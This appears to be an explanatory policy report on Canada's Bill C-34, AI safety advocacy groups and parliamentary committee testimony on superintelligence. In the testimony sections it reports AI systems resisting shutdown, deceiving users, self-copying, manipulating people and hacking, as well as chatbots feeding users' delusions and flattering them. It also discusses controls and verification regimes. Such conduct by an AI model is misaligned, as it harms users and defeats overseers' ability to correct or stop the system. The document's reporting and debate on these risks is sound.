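Michael Geist told the heritage committee on 1 December that there was much to support in the bill, including the duty to act responsibly. In his opening statement, which Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, published the next day, he then counted 50 key decisions that it leaves for later: 19 for cabinet and 31 for the Commission. For chatbot companies, the most important are:

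- how many users make a service regulated (cabinet);
- which single-purpose systems are exempt (cabinet);
- which design features must protect children (the Commission);
- which further measures companies must take on harmful content, crises and harmful behaviour (the Commission);
- which other behaviour counts as harmful (the Commission);
- when safety plans are due and what period they cover (the Commission).

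The objection is stronger for social media than for chatbots. The bill itself contains the crisis rule and the main behaviour rules for chatbots, so they could apply once cabinet had set the user threshold and brought them into force. By contrast, AIDA originally left even the definition of a high-impact system to regulations. Letting a regulator add new types of harmful behaviour also seems reasonable, since chatbots change faster than Parliament amends laws. There seems to be less reason for the bill to omit even a provisional user threshold.

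Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, proposed making the bill more detailed by requiring safety plans to address "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards", according to howardalaw. Companies would then know from the first day what the Commission expected. The bill covers chatbot safety plans in a separate section, so MPs would have to amend that section too for the change to affect companion apps.

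Laidlaw also advised delaying the under-16 account ban until the Commission could assess platforms' plans and exempt safe platforms. Geist wanted to remove the ban. He warned that age checks would make people hand over identity documents or submit to face scans, which cannot reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Age checks would affect chatbot users mainly where a service provides access to pornographic images. But if regulators later extended the checks to companion apps, the same accuracy and privacy problems would arise.

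### Privacy and speech

Civil liberties groups disagree about whether the bill needs amending or poses a more basic threat. The Justice Centre (2026), a legal advocacy group in Calgary, supports protecting children online but argues that vague duties on chatbots would encourage companies to censor too much. The chatbot section lacks the social media section's safeguard for expression, which supports this objection. A company faces penalties if its chatbot communicates too much harmful content, but none if it refuses to discuss a war, a genocide or a user's eating disorder. MPs could reduce this imbalance by adding the same safeguard to the chatbot section.

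Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* also argues that making companies disclose their criteria for reporting users will encourage them to hand over private chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The bill does not require companies to have such criteria, and the Commission must consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing its guidelines. Existing privacy law already lets businesses disclose information in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Even so, a company that has watched OpenAI face questions over Tumbler Ridge has good reason to report too many people, and the bill does not penalise careless reports.

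The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot. Inspectors could require a company to hand over any information they considered necessary to check compliance, which could include chat logs.

OpenMedia, the digital rights group, called the bill the first serious federal effort of its kind but asked for changes. Its executive director, Matt Hatfield, told the committee that companies should have to assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression, Schuler reported. Under the group's proposals, the Commission would have to do the same in writing whenever it reviewed a plan or issued an order. The group also wanted MPs from all parties to vet nominees to the Commission, and wanted the Commission to need a full quorum of members before it could act, which would end the chairperson's power to act alone. These changes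 would slow the Commission a little but make its decisions easier to defend in court.

The Conservatives have concentrated on hate speech, and howardalaw reported that they want the bill to use the stricter test from criminal law. The government's obvious answer is that the bill doesn't send anyone to jail. Taylor Owen of McGill University defended the bill by asking whether anyone has a Charter right "to receive amplified information". That is a good question about social media feeds, but it doesn't help much with chatbots, which write answers for one person rather than amplifying information.

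### Those who want more

Child welfare groups mostly welcomed the bill. Children First Canada said it put the burden where it belongs. UNICEF Canada called it a "thoughtful first step" but wanted the law to require consultation with young people, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The note records that Google offered to work with the government and that Meta was assessing the bill. The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* called for amendments to protect children's distinct rights.

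According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada also called the bill an important first step, but said its effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. His group has long been more concerned with the most capable AI systems, so its support for a chatbot bill was qualified from the start.

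Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, said Ottawa would have to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The bill covers manipulation that fosters emotional attachment, but it does not clearly cover a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion or praises a reckless plan when there is no sign of attachment. The Commission could add sycophancy to the list of harmful behaviours, though it would first need a workable way to distinguish it from ordinary encouragement.

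### Where the bill stands and what it leaves out

As of December 2026, the bill is still at the committee stage, with votes on amendments due in the new year. It must then pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate. Miller has said he is interested in extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox, howardalaw reported.

Even with the amendments under discussion, the bill would regulate how companies treat users of certain products and would not cover most other AI. It has no rules for AI used in hiring, credit scoring or government decisions. Its requirement to label realistic AI-made images and audio applies to social media platforms, so a company whose chatbot generated a fake photograph would not have to label it.

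The bill also has no general rules on the dangerous capabilities of AI models. Some dangerous answers would count as harmful content. Giving someone the expertise to carry out a terrorist attack, for instance, could fall under the seventh type, but helping an ordinary criminal break into a hospital's computers for ransom probably would not fit any of the seven. The company would have to mitigate the risk of giving users harmful answers, but would have no specific duty to test the underlying model's capabilities before releasing it.

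The duties would begin only when a company offers a chatbot to the public, so the bill would not close the gap in current law on models that a developer is still building or uses only internally.

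## Which organisations press for AI safety law, and what do they ask for?

Several small organisations want the federal government to address the dangers of frontier models, which current law and the pending bills largely do not cover. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) is the main Canadian group, and most of the others are based abroad. They all worry about superintelligence but disagree about whether Canada should ban it, negotiate over it or consult the public first. Other groups care more about chatbot users, civil liberties, economic sovereignty or weapons, and want Parliament to work on different laws.

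### AI Governance and Safety Canada

AIGS began in June 2022, when Wyatt Tessari L'Allié received a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good). The funding was for connecting Canadians who worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outcompete people in the real world. In *New Canada AI Safety & Governance community*, Tessari L'Allié (2022) invited them to join an online chat group. In April 2023, he and Mario Gibney, who had founded an AI safety meetup in Toronto, turned the network into a not-for-profit. *AIGS Canada Announces The Launch Of Its Not-For-Profit* (Tessari L'Allié and Gibney, 2023) describes it as cross-partisan, with members from universities, industry, the public service and civil society.

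Money has been the group's main problem. Tessari L'Allié (2026) recounts in *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* that its founders ruled out the usual American funders of AI safety work because foreign money would have hurt their credibility in Ottawa and charities could not pay for political activity. Talks with two large donors failed in 2023, and he kept working unpaid and in debt. On 1 September 2025 the group's bank account was empty and it owed a supplier $4,000. A fundraising email brought in $20,000 the next day.

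AIGS had revenue of $80,000 in 2025, twice the previous year's, and has since earned or been pledged $150,000 for 2026. About 700 people have signed up to volunteer, but Tessari L'Allié is the only full-time employee, so much of the work has slowed when he has been ill.

AIGS Canada's main product is a yearly policy paper. The top recommendation in *Governing AI* (2023) was a central team of AI experts in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. In the 2024 update, it was a ministry of AI. AIGS says the government adopted both recommendations. Carney later appointed an AI minister, but that alone does not show that the paper influenced the decision.

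AIGS also responds to government consultations, including those on the voluntary code and the directive on automated decisions, according to AIGS Canada's *Our Work*. Its attempts to reach the public have gone less well. It planned a series of public events, which Yoshua Bengio endorsed, but found no major sponsor. During the 2025 election it ran a Coalition for Responsible AI to make AI a campaign issue, but the election was mostly about who could best stand up to Donald Trump, and few people noticed the coalition.

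### The October 2025 white paper

AIGS Canada (2025) released its third paper on 21 October 2025, during the government's 30-day consultation. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, Tessari L'Allié (2025) starts from the leading companies' statements that they are trying to build AGI and might succeed within one to three years. He expects this to cause several crises at once: serious accidents and attacks, conflict between states, mass unemployment, falling tax revenue and public unrest.

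He argues that no country can protect itself alone, because an uncontrollable system built anywhere would threaten everyone, and a country that paused by itself would be at the mercy of those that did not. He concludes that "every responsible path forward on AI requires a global deal". Canada could broker one because it has a good reputation and strong researchers, and is unlikely to build AGI first.

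The paper has four recommendations for the federal government, all with a deadline of September 2026:

1. Make AI a top priority. The prime minister would chair a permanent task force on AGI that involved key ministers, opposition leaders and premiers. The government would also reconsider other files and projects that AGI is likely to disrupt.
2. Lead the global response. Canada would start international talks, host a summit by early 2026 and fund research on how to govern AGI. The talks would cover whether to attempt a global pause or build a shared international laboratory, a "CERN for AGI".
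3. Build resilience at home. Ottawa would expand Canadian computing capacity, diversify supply chains, prepare for lower income tax revenue and greater need for assistance, and strengthen critical infrastructure. It would also require labels on AI content and ban "unacceptable capabilities".
4. Hold a national conversation. Nationwide consultations would inform people about AGI, ask them about the main decisions and feed the results into domestic and foreign policy.

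The plan contains surprisingly little legislation for a group that has spent years working on AI law. A prime minister can set up a task force or host a summit without a vote in Parliament. The labelling rule and the ban would probably need statutes, but Tessari L'Allié does not list the capabilities he considers unacceptable. The group's 2024 brief on AIDA was more specific.

He told the House ethics committee (ETHI) in January 2026 that Parliament should pass a very general law and let a regulator write new rules "practically overnight" as the technology changes, with close outside oversight to prevent abuse. He admitted that he knew of no government that worked this way and could not promise it would succeed. He added that more money for existing regulators might protect people faster.

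In the white paper, Tessari L'Allié wants the public, scientists and other countries to help decide whether anyone should build AGI, and AIGS does not demand a permanent ban on it. He told ETHI that in the long term only an international agreement could prevent such systems, at least until people know how to control them.

### ControlAI

ControlAI is a London-based non-profit that works solely to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its founder and chief executive is Andrea Miotti. It began meeting British lawmakers and, according to its *2025 Impact report*, plans to have a presence in every G7 country. Samuel Buteau leads its Canadian work, which ControlAI describes mainly as briefing MPs and senators. He previously worked with Bengio on AI safety at Mila, Quebec's AI institute.

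Connor Leahy presented the group's three requests to ETHI on 1 December 2025. He appeared as head of Conjecture, an AI safety company, but was also an adviser to ControlAI and later became its US director. The other witness that hour, Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour, had helped found ControlAI. Leahy asked Canada to:

1. publicly recognise superintelligence as a national and global security threat that could cause human extinction;
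2. begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit its development, and to restrict and monitor its precursors;
3. prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil.

Miotti repeated the requests in January and added that Canada should form a coalition with other middle powers. He sees a domestic ban partly as a way to set an example for other countries. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996, Japan and Britain moved to ban human reproductive cloning, and many other countries followed.

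The third request, for a domestic ban, depends on the audience. When Leahy addressed the Senate's transport and communications committee in April 2026, he asked the government to monitor the threat and prepare detailed plans for different scenarios, but did not ask for a domestic ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which it asks parliamentarians to support, also omits a Canadian ban and calls for an international "trust but verify" regime. The group still encourages the public to ask MPs for a law against developing superintelligence, but it seems to regard the treaty as its most important request.

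Leahy proposed that the United States and its allies join the regime first and then try to bring in hostile countries. He told senators that if someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, governments should reserve a right to self-defence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction.

A ban on superintelligence would be hard to enforce on its own, because inspectors cannot examine a system that does not exist yet. Enforcement would therefore depend largely on rules for precursors, the technologies and abilities that could lead to superintelligence. Alfour compared these rules with controls on nuclear, biological and chemical materials, where governments prohibit the most dangerous programmes and regulate their inputs.

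Leahy would treat precursors differently according to their other uses. Data centres are valuable to the economy, and hacking skills are valuable to armies, even though both could help produce an uncontrollable AI. He said countries should restrict these by international agreement, so that no country gives up these benefits while others advance. AI that can advance AI research without human oversight has fewer other uses. It could also start a loop in which each system helps build a more capable one, too fast for people to intervene. He wanted the treaty to restrict and monitor such self-improvement.

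Alfour suggested tracking how few humans a company needs to develop its next model. He gave no number at which a government should step in, and called the choice of capabilities to regulate "a moving target". These rules would probably affect companies long before the ban did, because developers already use AI more and more to build AI, as he told MPs.

Specialised AI would stay legal. Miotti gave the examples of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a system that finds cancer in medical images. He thinks current laws can handle the risks of such tools.

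### Other groups that focus on superintelligence

Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which is based in the United States, has been working on AI for about ten years. It made the most detailed domestic proposals of the foreign groups. According to the transcript of the February 2026 hearing, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had three requests:

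- support "tool AI", which has a defined purpose and helps people instead of replacing them;
- require meaningful human control of all AI systems, and hold users liable for systems they control, or developers and deployers jointly liable where control is inadequate;
- prohibit superintelligence until there is evidence that it is safe and controllable, and wide public support for it.

Aguirre and Tegmark also wanted an outside authority to approve AI products before sale, much as regulators approve medicines. A company would state what its product was for and show that it did this safely. That would be fairly easy for a calendar assistant but much harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to test. Aguirre saw this difficulty as an advantage, because it would push companies towards specific tools. Tegmark said nobody can yet guarantee that today's systems won't help terrorists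 make biological weapons. If the authority required such a guarantee, the rule could keep most frontier models off the Canadian market.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California non-profit founded in 2000. Its researchers helped create the field of AI alignment (how to make AI reliably do what people want). Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, grew up in Ontario. He told ETHI in November 2025 that Canada should start a global conversation about stopping the race to superintelligence, and suggested that the House ask company leaders to testify about the danger under oath. He did not ask Canada to stop alone, because that would not prevent others from building a dangerous system. He said an international agreement could work by restricting the specialised chips and huge data centres that the race requires.

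David Krueger, a computer science professor at the Université de Montréal, founded Evitable, a non-profit that wants an indefinite pause in advanced AI development. He testified as an individual, alongside the Future of Life Institute. He asked every country to make slowing or pausing AI its top foreign policy priority, and said governments could, if necessary, get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In a Merion West interview, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he also called for enforceable international limits on what AI can do.

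Krueger told MPs that current safety tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. On that view, a company should not be allowed to release a model just because it passed every test.

Evitable funded itself at first and then sought donations. Its early fundraising page listed about $40,000 in tentative private commitments, and the group hoped for grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, which also paid for Tessari L'Allié's first year. The groups are separate, but some of them draw on the same few donors. Despite its founder's job in Montreal, Evitable planned its 2026 work around the US midterm elections.

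PauseAI is an international grassroots movement with a Montreal community. It supported PauseAI Montreal's petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, which called for international AI summits to return to their original subject, safety.

### Groups with other priorities

Etienne Brisson, an entrepreneur from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after ChatGPT convinced a relative that it was conscious. Brisson told ETHI that the man had no history of mental illness, but within days had cut off his family and was in a psychiatric ward. In its first eight months, the project collected about 300 cases of psychosis linked to chatbots, including 82 hospitalisations and about a dozen deaths. People brought these cases to the project, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is or how often the chatbot caused it, but they suggest that it can also affect adults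 with no earlier diagnosis. Brisson wants companies to study how chatbots affect users before launch, and users to understand how often chatbots make things up.

Civil liberties groups have focused on who gets to shape AI policy. They joined others in signing the open letter against the 30-day consultation, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). OpenMedia has asked its supporters to write to MPs about AI because, it says, industry lobbying is "deafening and constant". It wants rules that protect people's rights and keep Canadian data and infrastructure under Canadian control.

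The Canadian SHIELD Institute, a think tank, works on economic sovereignty and market power. Its managing director, Vas Bednar, told ETHI in December 2025 that politicians had spent years debating privacy and consent while companies put AI to use. She wanted them to start from particular uses:

- **Prices.** Landlords, grocers and ticket sellers use algorithms to set prices, sometimes for each customer.
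- **Music.** Listeners cannot reliably recognise synthetic songs unless someone labels them. AI-generated material does not count as Canadian content under the country's cultural rules, but those rules do not settle how to label it.
- **Payments.** AI agents are starting to buy things without a person initiating each transaction, and Bednar asked whether banking law's principles of fairness and oversight should apply.
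- **Chatbots.** People should know when they are talking to a machine.

Bill C-34 would partly cover the last item, though only for regulated services. Bednar also warned that Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico prevents the country from auditing algorithms or requiring companies to keep data in Canada. The warning somewhat overstates the limit on audits, because the agreement lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation. The agreement would be a more serious obstacle to a law requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before selling in Canada.

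In its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, also favours working through existing channels. It wants current regulators to find the gaps in their own rules, and it wants the privacy and online safety bills to deal with deepfakes, disinformation and risks to children.

Mines Action Canada co-founded Stop Killer Robots, which began campaigning in 2013 against weapons that find and attack targets without human intervention. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer writing for the group, calls for a binding treaty on such weapons and for domestic rules such as import controls or independent audits. A person would have to be able to stop the weapon and answer for what it did. Giuliani also suggests that developers of general-purpose AI check for possible military misuse before release, since a model sold for harmless purposes can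 end up in a weapon.

### Where the requests overlap and conflict

The table shows each group's main requests. A dash means that the item is not among them.

| Group | Duties for companies | Treaty | Ban | Institutions | Public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGS | Label AI content | Yes, with Canada hosting talks | "Unacceptable capabilities" | Task force under the prime minister; fast-moving regulator | Nationwide |
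| ControlAI | — | Prohibit superintelligence and control its precursors | Superintelligence, in Canada and abroad | Government monitoring and scenario planning | — |
| Future of Life Institute | Approval before sale; liability | — | Superintelligence, until safe and widely supported | Outside authority to approve products | Public support needed to lift the ban |
| MIRI | — | Stop the race to superintelligence | Only by international agreement | Company leaders to testify under oath | Global conversation |
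| Evitable and Krueger | — | Pause AI, possibly by eliminating advanced chips | Indefinite pause | — | — |
| Human Line Project | Study effects on users before launch | — | — | — | — |
| OpenMedia | Protect rights and privacy | — | — | Cross-party vetting of the Digital Safety Commission | More weight for the public than for industry |
| Canadian SHIELD Institute | Disclose AI use; rules for pricing and payments | — | — | — | — |
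| Mines Action Canada | Audits, including for military misuse | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | — | Inclusive drafting of AI law |

Testing before release is the demand these organisations could most easily campaign for together. The Future of Life Institute, the Human Line Project and Mines Action Canada all want some form of it, though they would test for different things. A single law could require developers to check whether a model deepens users' delusions, helps someone make a biological weapon or could guide an armed drone. Krueger's objection would still apply to the most capable systems, but it is a weaker reason to skip tests of today's chatbots.

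The campaigners' positions on computing power are harder to reconcile. AIGS, like the government, wants more of it in Canada. MIRI wants to restrict the largest data centres, and Krueger is willing to eliminate advanced chips altogether. Ottawa could build modest facilities for existing AI and still support a treaty on the largest ones, but it is awkward for an MP to hear people who share the same fear ask for both more data centres and fewer chips.

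The groups also disagree about how quickly a regulator should be able to act. Tessari L'Allié wants a regulator that can change its rules almost immediately, while OpenMedia's amendments to Bill C-34 would add steps before the Digital Safety Commission could act. Parliament could allow emergency rules that expire unless the regulator justifies them later, but neither has proposed this.

AIGS is closer to the civil liberties groups than to ControlAI on consultation. It wants Canadians to help decide whether AGI should exist, while ControlAI wants the government to commit to a prohibition now. The Future of Life Institute takes a position between the two, asking for a ban first that could be lifted only with public agreement.

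The advocates compete most sharply for Parliament's time. Bednar wants MPs to regulate what companies already do with AI. Tessari L'Allié warned them against playing "whack-a-mole with current AI impacts" while ignoring where the technology is going. Miotti told ETHI that Parliament should not have to choose, because existing law can handle many current harms while Parliament writes new law for superintelligence. That is reasonable in principle, but committees have a limited number of meetings. When the House industry committee studied AI in 2026, Giuliani found that autonomous weapons came up only once.

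## What happened when these organisations testified to committees?

Most of the groups that worry about superintelligence sent someone to testify in Ottawa between November 2025 and April 2026. Nearly all of them appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI), as part of a study of AI that Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois had proposed and the committee had agreed to on 17 September 2025. At the first meeting, Thériault said "it blew me away" to read a warning from leading AI scientists that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

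The witnesses gave very similar opening statements, but the exchanges that followed varied more. The witnesses only partly answered some of the most important questions.

### Malo Bourgon, 26 November 2025

Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), testified at the first meeting alongside Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer who wanted Canada to look for gaps in its existing laws before writing new ones. Members could choose whom to question, and Bourgon did not speak in 3 of the 11 turns. The Conservative MP Michael Cooper questioned only Guilmain, mostly about the European Union's AI Act and its cost to business, and then about Britain's sector-by-sector approach.

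Michael Barrett, another Conservative, asked Bourgon whether voluntary codes could prevent the worst case, or whether Canada needed a moratorium on development until it had strong rules. Bourgon replied that the effort should go into agreements with other countries, which amounted to rejecting a moratorium in Canada alone. He did not say whether the voluntary code was good enough for the AI that Canadians already use.

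Thériault asked whether the scientists behind the warning were alarmists, and Bourgon said no. Thériault had also read MIRI's proposal for an "off-switch" and asked what it meant. Bourgon explained that it meant the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict the most advanced development if governments ever decided to, not a button for turning off all AI. He conceded that governments did not yet have the political will.

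Although Bourgon's main request was that Canada start a worldwide conversation about AI, he gave a thin answer when the Liberal MP Linda Lapointe asked where it should start. He mentioned the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and left the choice to experts in diplomacy.

Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, sorted people into "doomers", realists and enthusiasts, and put Bourgon in the first group. He recalled that scientists had once said travelling in a car at 100 kilometres an hour would kill people, and asked what made AI so different that Parliament had to hurry. Bourgon granted that many past warnings had been wrong, but said nuclear weapons had turned out to be as dangerous as people feared. He argued that AI also differs from earlier machines because it could take over the thinking that goes into inventing new ones. To explain the urgency, he offered only his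 own expectation that the technology would arrive sooner than people once thought, and he admitted that such forecasts are notoriously hard.

### Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, 1 December 2025

Leahy and Alfour appeared for Conjecture, their AI safety company, though both had ties to ControlAI. When Hardy asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped research towards superintelligence and other countries didn't, ETHI's chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to answer. Alfour said he had heard three concerns. He answered the first by saying that stopping would not hurt Canada because no country could control such a system, but the chair cut him off before he could address the other two.

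Barrett returned to the subject later, asking whether Canada would be left watching an arms race if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty, and whether it could use AI to defend itself. Alfour now had time to divide the problem into two stages. Once anyone builds superintelligence, he said, every country loses, including the one that built it. Before then, he said, countries are in a real race because stronger systems bring benefits, so they need an agreement. His reply is coherent, but it concedes much of Hardy's point, since a country that held back early would give up some of those benefits. Alfour did not say whether defensive AI would work.

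Barrett had also asked for examples of safeguards that a company or government was already using successfully. Alfour and Leahy each responded with a proposal instead. Alfour wanted to control the development of superintelligence and apply strict liability rules to today's products. Leahy wanted that liability to fall on developers, who are best placed to prevent harm, rather than on users.

Two Liberals asked about the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal research body. Lapointe asked how important such institutes were. Alfour said it was "quite important" to know what the latest systems can do, but that tests had already shown some could manipulate people and hack computers, so it was time to act. Leslie Church then asked how CAISI's mandate could grow. Neither witness had dealt with the institute much. Alfour noted that it only observes. Alfour said someone should have the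 power to constrain companies, but whether that should be CAISI was "beyond my pay grade". Leahy stressed the need for non-partisan technical advice and warned that AI companies make lucrative offers to the people who give it.

These answers wasted an opportunity. The government was already paying for CAISI, and its own MPs were asking how to strengthen it. A witness could have suggested giving CAISI the right to test models before release, for example, without first persuading anyone to create a new body.

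Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, asked whether the existing federal AI strategy was right to list commercialisation first and standards second. Leahy said it was not. Mantle then asked Alfour to confirm that protection should come first. Alfour replied that there were many ways to benefit humanity and that he was hopeful about AI in education.

The Liberal MP Abdelhaq Sari asked whether the witnesses wanted to halt the development of AI or its use. Leahy said they did not want to stop people using today's products, many of which they enjoyed themselves. He said they wanted to stop the development of superintelligence, because such a system would probably be a computer file that nobody could be sure of deleting.

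Thériault, an MP, asked the witnesses about MIRI's off-switch proposal. Leahy, a campaigner, did not know the proposal but saw value in stop buttons. Leahy warned, however, that people might not recognise the first superintelligent system until it was too late to press one.

### Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, 26 January 2026

Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), was the only witness before ETHI for an hour. Barrett, the first member to question him, asked which "specific evidence-based risks" justified urgent federal action, and how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié listed chatbots that had talked teenagers into suicide, fewer jobs for young people, and record levels of scams. He said that none of these harms justified action across the whole government, but that they mattered because of where AI was heading. He added that company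 leaders and other experts thought smarter-than-human AI was possible in two to five years.

This answer was candid, but it did not give Barrett what he had asked for, because the evidence was about the smaller harms and the case for urgency was a forecast. A forecast can justify preparing, as it does with floods, but Tessari L'Allié made that argument only later, to Thériault, who already agreed with him. Barrett ended his turn by suggesting that Parliament might first have to deal with today's "very real and serious challenges", such as sexual deepfakes.

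The group's white paper makes four recommendations, one of which is stronger defences against cyber-attacks, drones and weapons of mass destruction. Thériault, who had read the paper, asked whether defence was "a losing strategy" against systems that keep getting more powerful. "Absolutely," said Tessari L'Allié, adding that defences would help for a while but that no country could protect itself against an AI able to thwart all its plans.

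In a second turn, Thériault asked why Canada should not simply seek a global ban. Tessari L'Allié replied that if companies in downtown Montreal or Toronto were developing nuclear technology that endangered everyone nearby, the government would send in the police. He agreed that a global deal could quickly become a ban, or at least "provide a break". The white paper had left that choice more open.

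Other members raised more immediate concerns. Cooper asked about teenagers' use of AI companions, and whether Canada had figures like those from the American survey in which 72% of teenagers had tried one. Tessari L'Allié thought the Canadian figures were similar but had not seen any. Church asked what an AI label would look like to an ordinary user. Tessari L'Allié suggested coloured text, or a background tone on the radio, but conceded that anyone could remove a label from text by photographing the text.

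Church also asked the witness which "unacceptable capabilities" his group wanted to ban, since the white paper did not list them. The witness named systems that refuse to shut down, deceive users, alter themselves without notice or copy themselves to other servers. He said this list mirrored the EU's AI Act, but that is mostly wrong. The Act bans practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, but it does not ban self-copying or resistance to shutdown.

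Hardy then raised jobs, food banks and drinking water. He said he had read that writing one email with AI used about 500 millilitres of water. Tessari L'Allié replied that companies do not publish exact numbers and that other estimates put the impact close to that of a golf course. He said the first step was to force companies to disclose their consumption.

The Liberal MP Gurbux Saini asked whether regulation helps or hinders innovation. Tessari L'Allié called it a tough question and said his group did not call for much new regulation, because rules for today's AI could be out of date within a month. He preferred simple measures, such as banning deepfakes, and more money for existing regulators. A few minutes later, he argued to Hardy and Lapointe for a powerful, fast-moving regulator. He did not present the simpler measures as a first step toward that regulator, though the two positions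 can be reconciled that way.

### The second hour: Andrea Miotti, Steven Adler and Etienne Brisson

Miotti, the head of ControlAI, then appeared with Brisson of the Human Line Project and Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. Barrett gave each of them about 30 seconds to say whether Canada needed a separate AI law. Miotti and Adler said yes. Brisson said it was hard to start from scratch and to know where the technology would be in a few years.

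Barrett returned to deepfakes, asking how to stop them before they spread. Miotti treated the recent scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a symptom of a larger problem, that companies cannot control what they build. Adler said xAI had simply neglected to use guardrails. This explanation fits the case better, because leaving out a known safeguard is a choice, and existing kinds of law can deal with it. Miotti also said that current harms should fall under existing law, but he ran out of time as he turned to liability.

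Cooper's exchange with Adler was perhaps the most effective of the study. OpenAI, defending a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, had said that its moderation tool could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Cooper asked how this could be reconciled with what ChatGPT had told the boy. Adler, who had helped create the tool, said it was useful only if the company used it, and asked, "if you leave it on the shelf, then where is the impact?" He was speaking as an individual, without the backing of a campaign.

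Thériault asked Miotti how anyone could verify a ban on superintelligence. Miotti answered that the largest AI projects need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and chips that very few companies make. Governments could require data centre operators to report a customer's illegal project and cut it off. This explains how inspectors would find the data centres, but not how they would tell a forbidden project from a permitted one running on the same chips.

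Sari told the witnesses that superintelligence already existed and was "taking over as we speak". Nobody corrected him, and Brisson also replied as though superintelligence existed. When Hardy asked whether experts agreed about the risks, Brisson said they all did, at least on the big ones. But the lawyer Carole Piovesan had already told the committee in December that leading researchers were divided.

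### The Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, 2 February 2026

A week later, ETHI heard from Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and from Krueger, a professor at the Université de Montréal. Barrett asked Aguirre what minimum safeguards Canada should insist on. Aguirre named only one, an independent body that would test systems before they went on sale. He argued that this would help business because people avoid AI they do not trust. Barrett then asked what would make companies change direction. Aguirre answered with the comparison to drug approval, which explains the rule he wanted but not how a country with a small share of the market would enforce it. Tegmark had told the committee that companies would threaten to leave and then stay, as OpenAI had done in Europe.

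Lapointe said the committee had heard from only one woman, and asked whether women who research AI saw the risks differently. At least two women, Piovesan and Vas Bednar of the Canadian SHIELD Institute, had testified by then. Krueger said the witness list reflected the small number of women in the field. He named several women who shared his concerns but none who disagreed with him.

Thériault's question about verification produced three different answers in one turn:

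- Aguirre said that AI chips can have security features built in, so that an authority could check their use or disable them remotely, as a phone company can with a stolen phone.
- Krueger thought such schemes were less reliable than closing the factories and no longer making the chips.
- Tegmark said he was "not talking about a pause on AI at all", only on products such as AI girlfriends for 12-year-olds and systems that help terrorists make biological weapons.

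An MP who wanted to support these witnesses would have had trouble saying what they wanted.

Church asked where lawmakers should begin. Tegmark said he would start with child safety because it was "politically salient and winnable", and estimated that about 95% of Republicans and Democrats in the United States supported action. He said that once AI companies had to meet one safety standard, governments could add others, on biological weapons or the overthrow of governments. Church then asked Aguirre whether anyone was drafting a model code that countries could adopt. Aguirre described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which nobody builds the means to test AI until a law requires tests, but did not say whether such a code existed.

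Near the end, Thériault asked what the committee could do to get international negotiations started, and the chair asked for ten-second answers. Aguirre said Canada could declare that nobody should build superintelligence. Krueger told members to speak to everyone they knew who had influence. Neither mentioned that the committee could put a recommendation in its report.

Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne testified next. Barrett asked whether he had the powers he needed to protect children from deepfakes. Dufresne said he needed the power to issue orders, and told Sari that he had already sent the committee seven priority recommendations. His subject was narrower and he had an existing law to amend, but his requests were also much easier to turn into a bill.

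### Who sat at the table

These four meetings had 14 witnesses:

| Type of witness | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits concerned with superintelligence | 5 | Bourgon, Tessari L'Allié, Miotti, Aguirre, Tegmark |
| Non-profit concerned with chatbot users | 1 | Brisson |
| AI safety company | 2 | Leahy, Alfour |
| Researchers speaking for themselves | 2 | Krueger, Adler |
| Lawyers in private practice | 2 | Guilmain, Piovesan |
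| Office of the Privacy Commissioner | 2 | Dufresne, Marc Chénier |

Nine of the 14 witnesses thought governments should stop or restrict the development of superintelligence. Krueger was the only witness who appeared purely as an academic, though Aguirre and Tegmark are also professors. The only industry witnesses, Leahy and Alfour, came to warn about the industry. No company that builds frontier models sent anyone to these meetings. Different witnesses, including Bednar and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, appeared at other meetings in the study.

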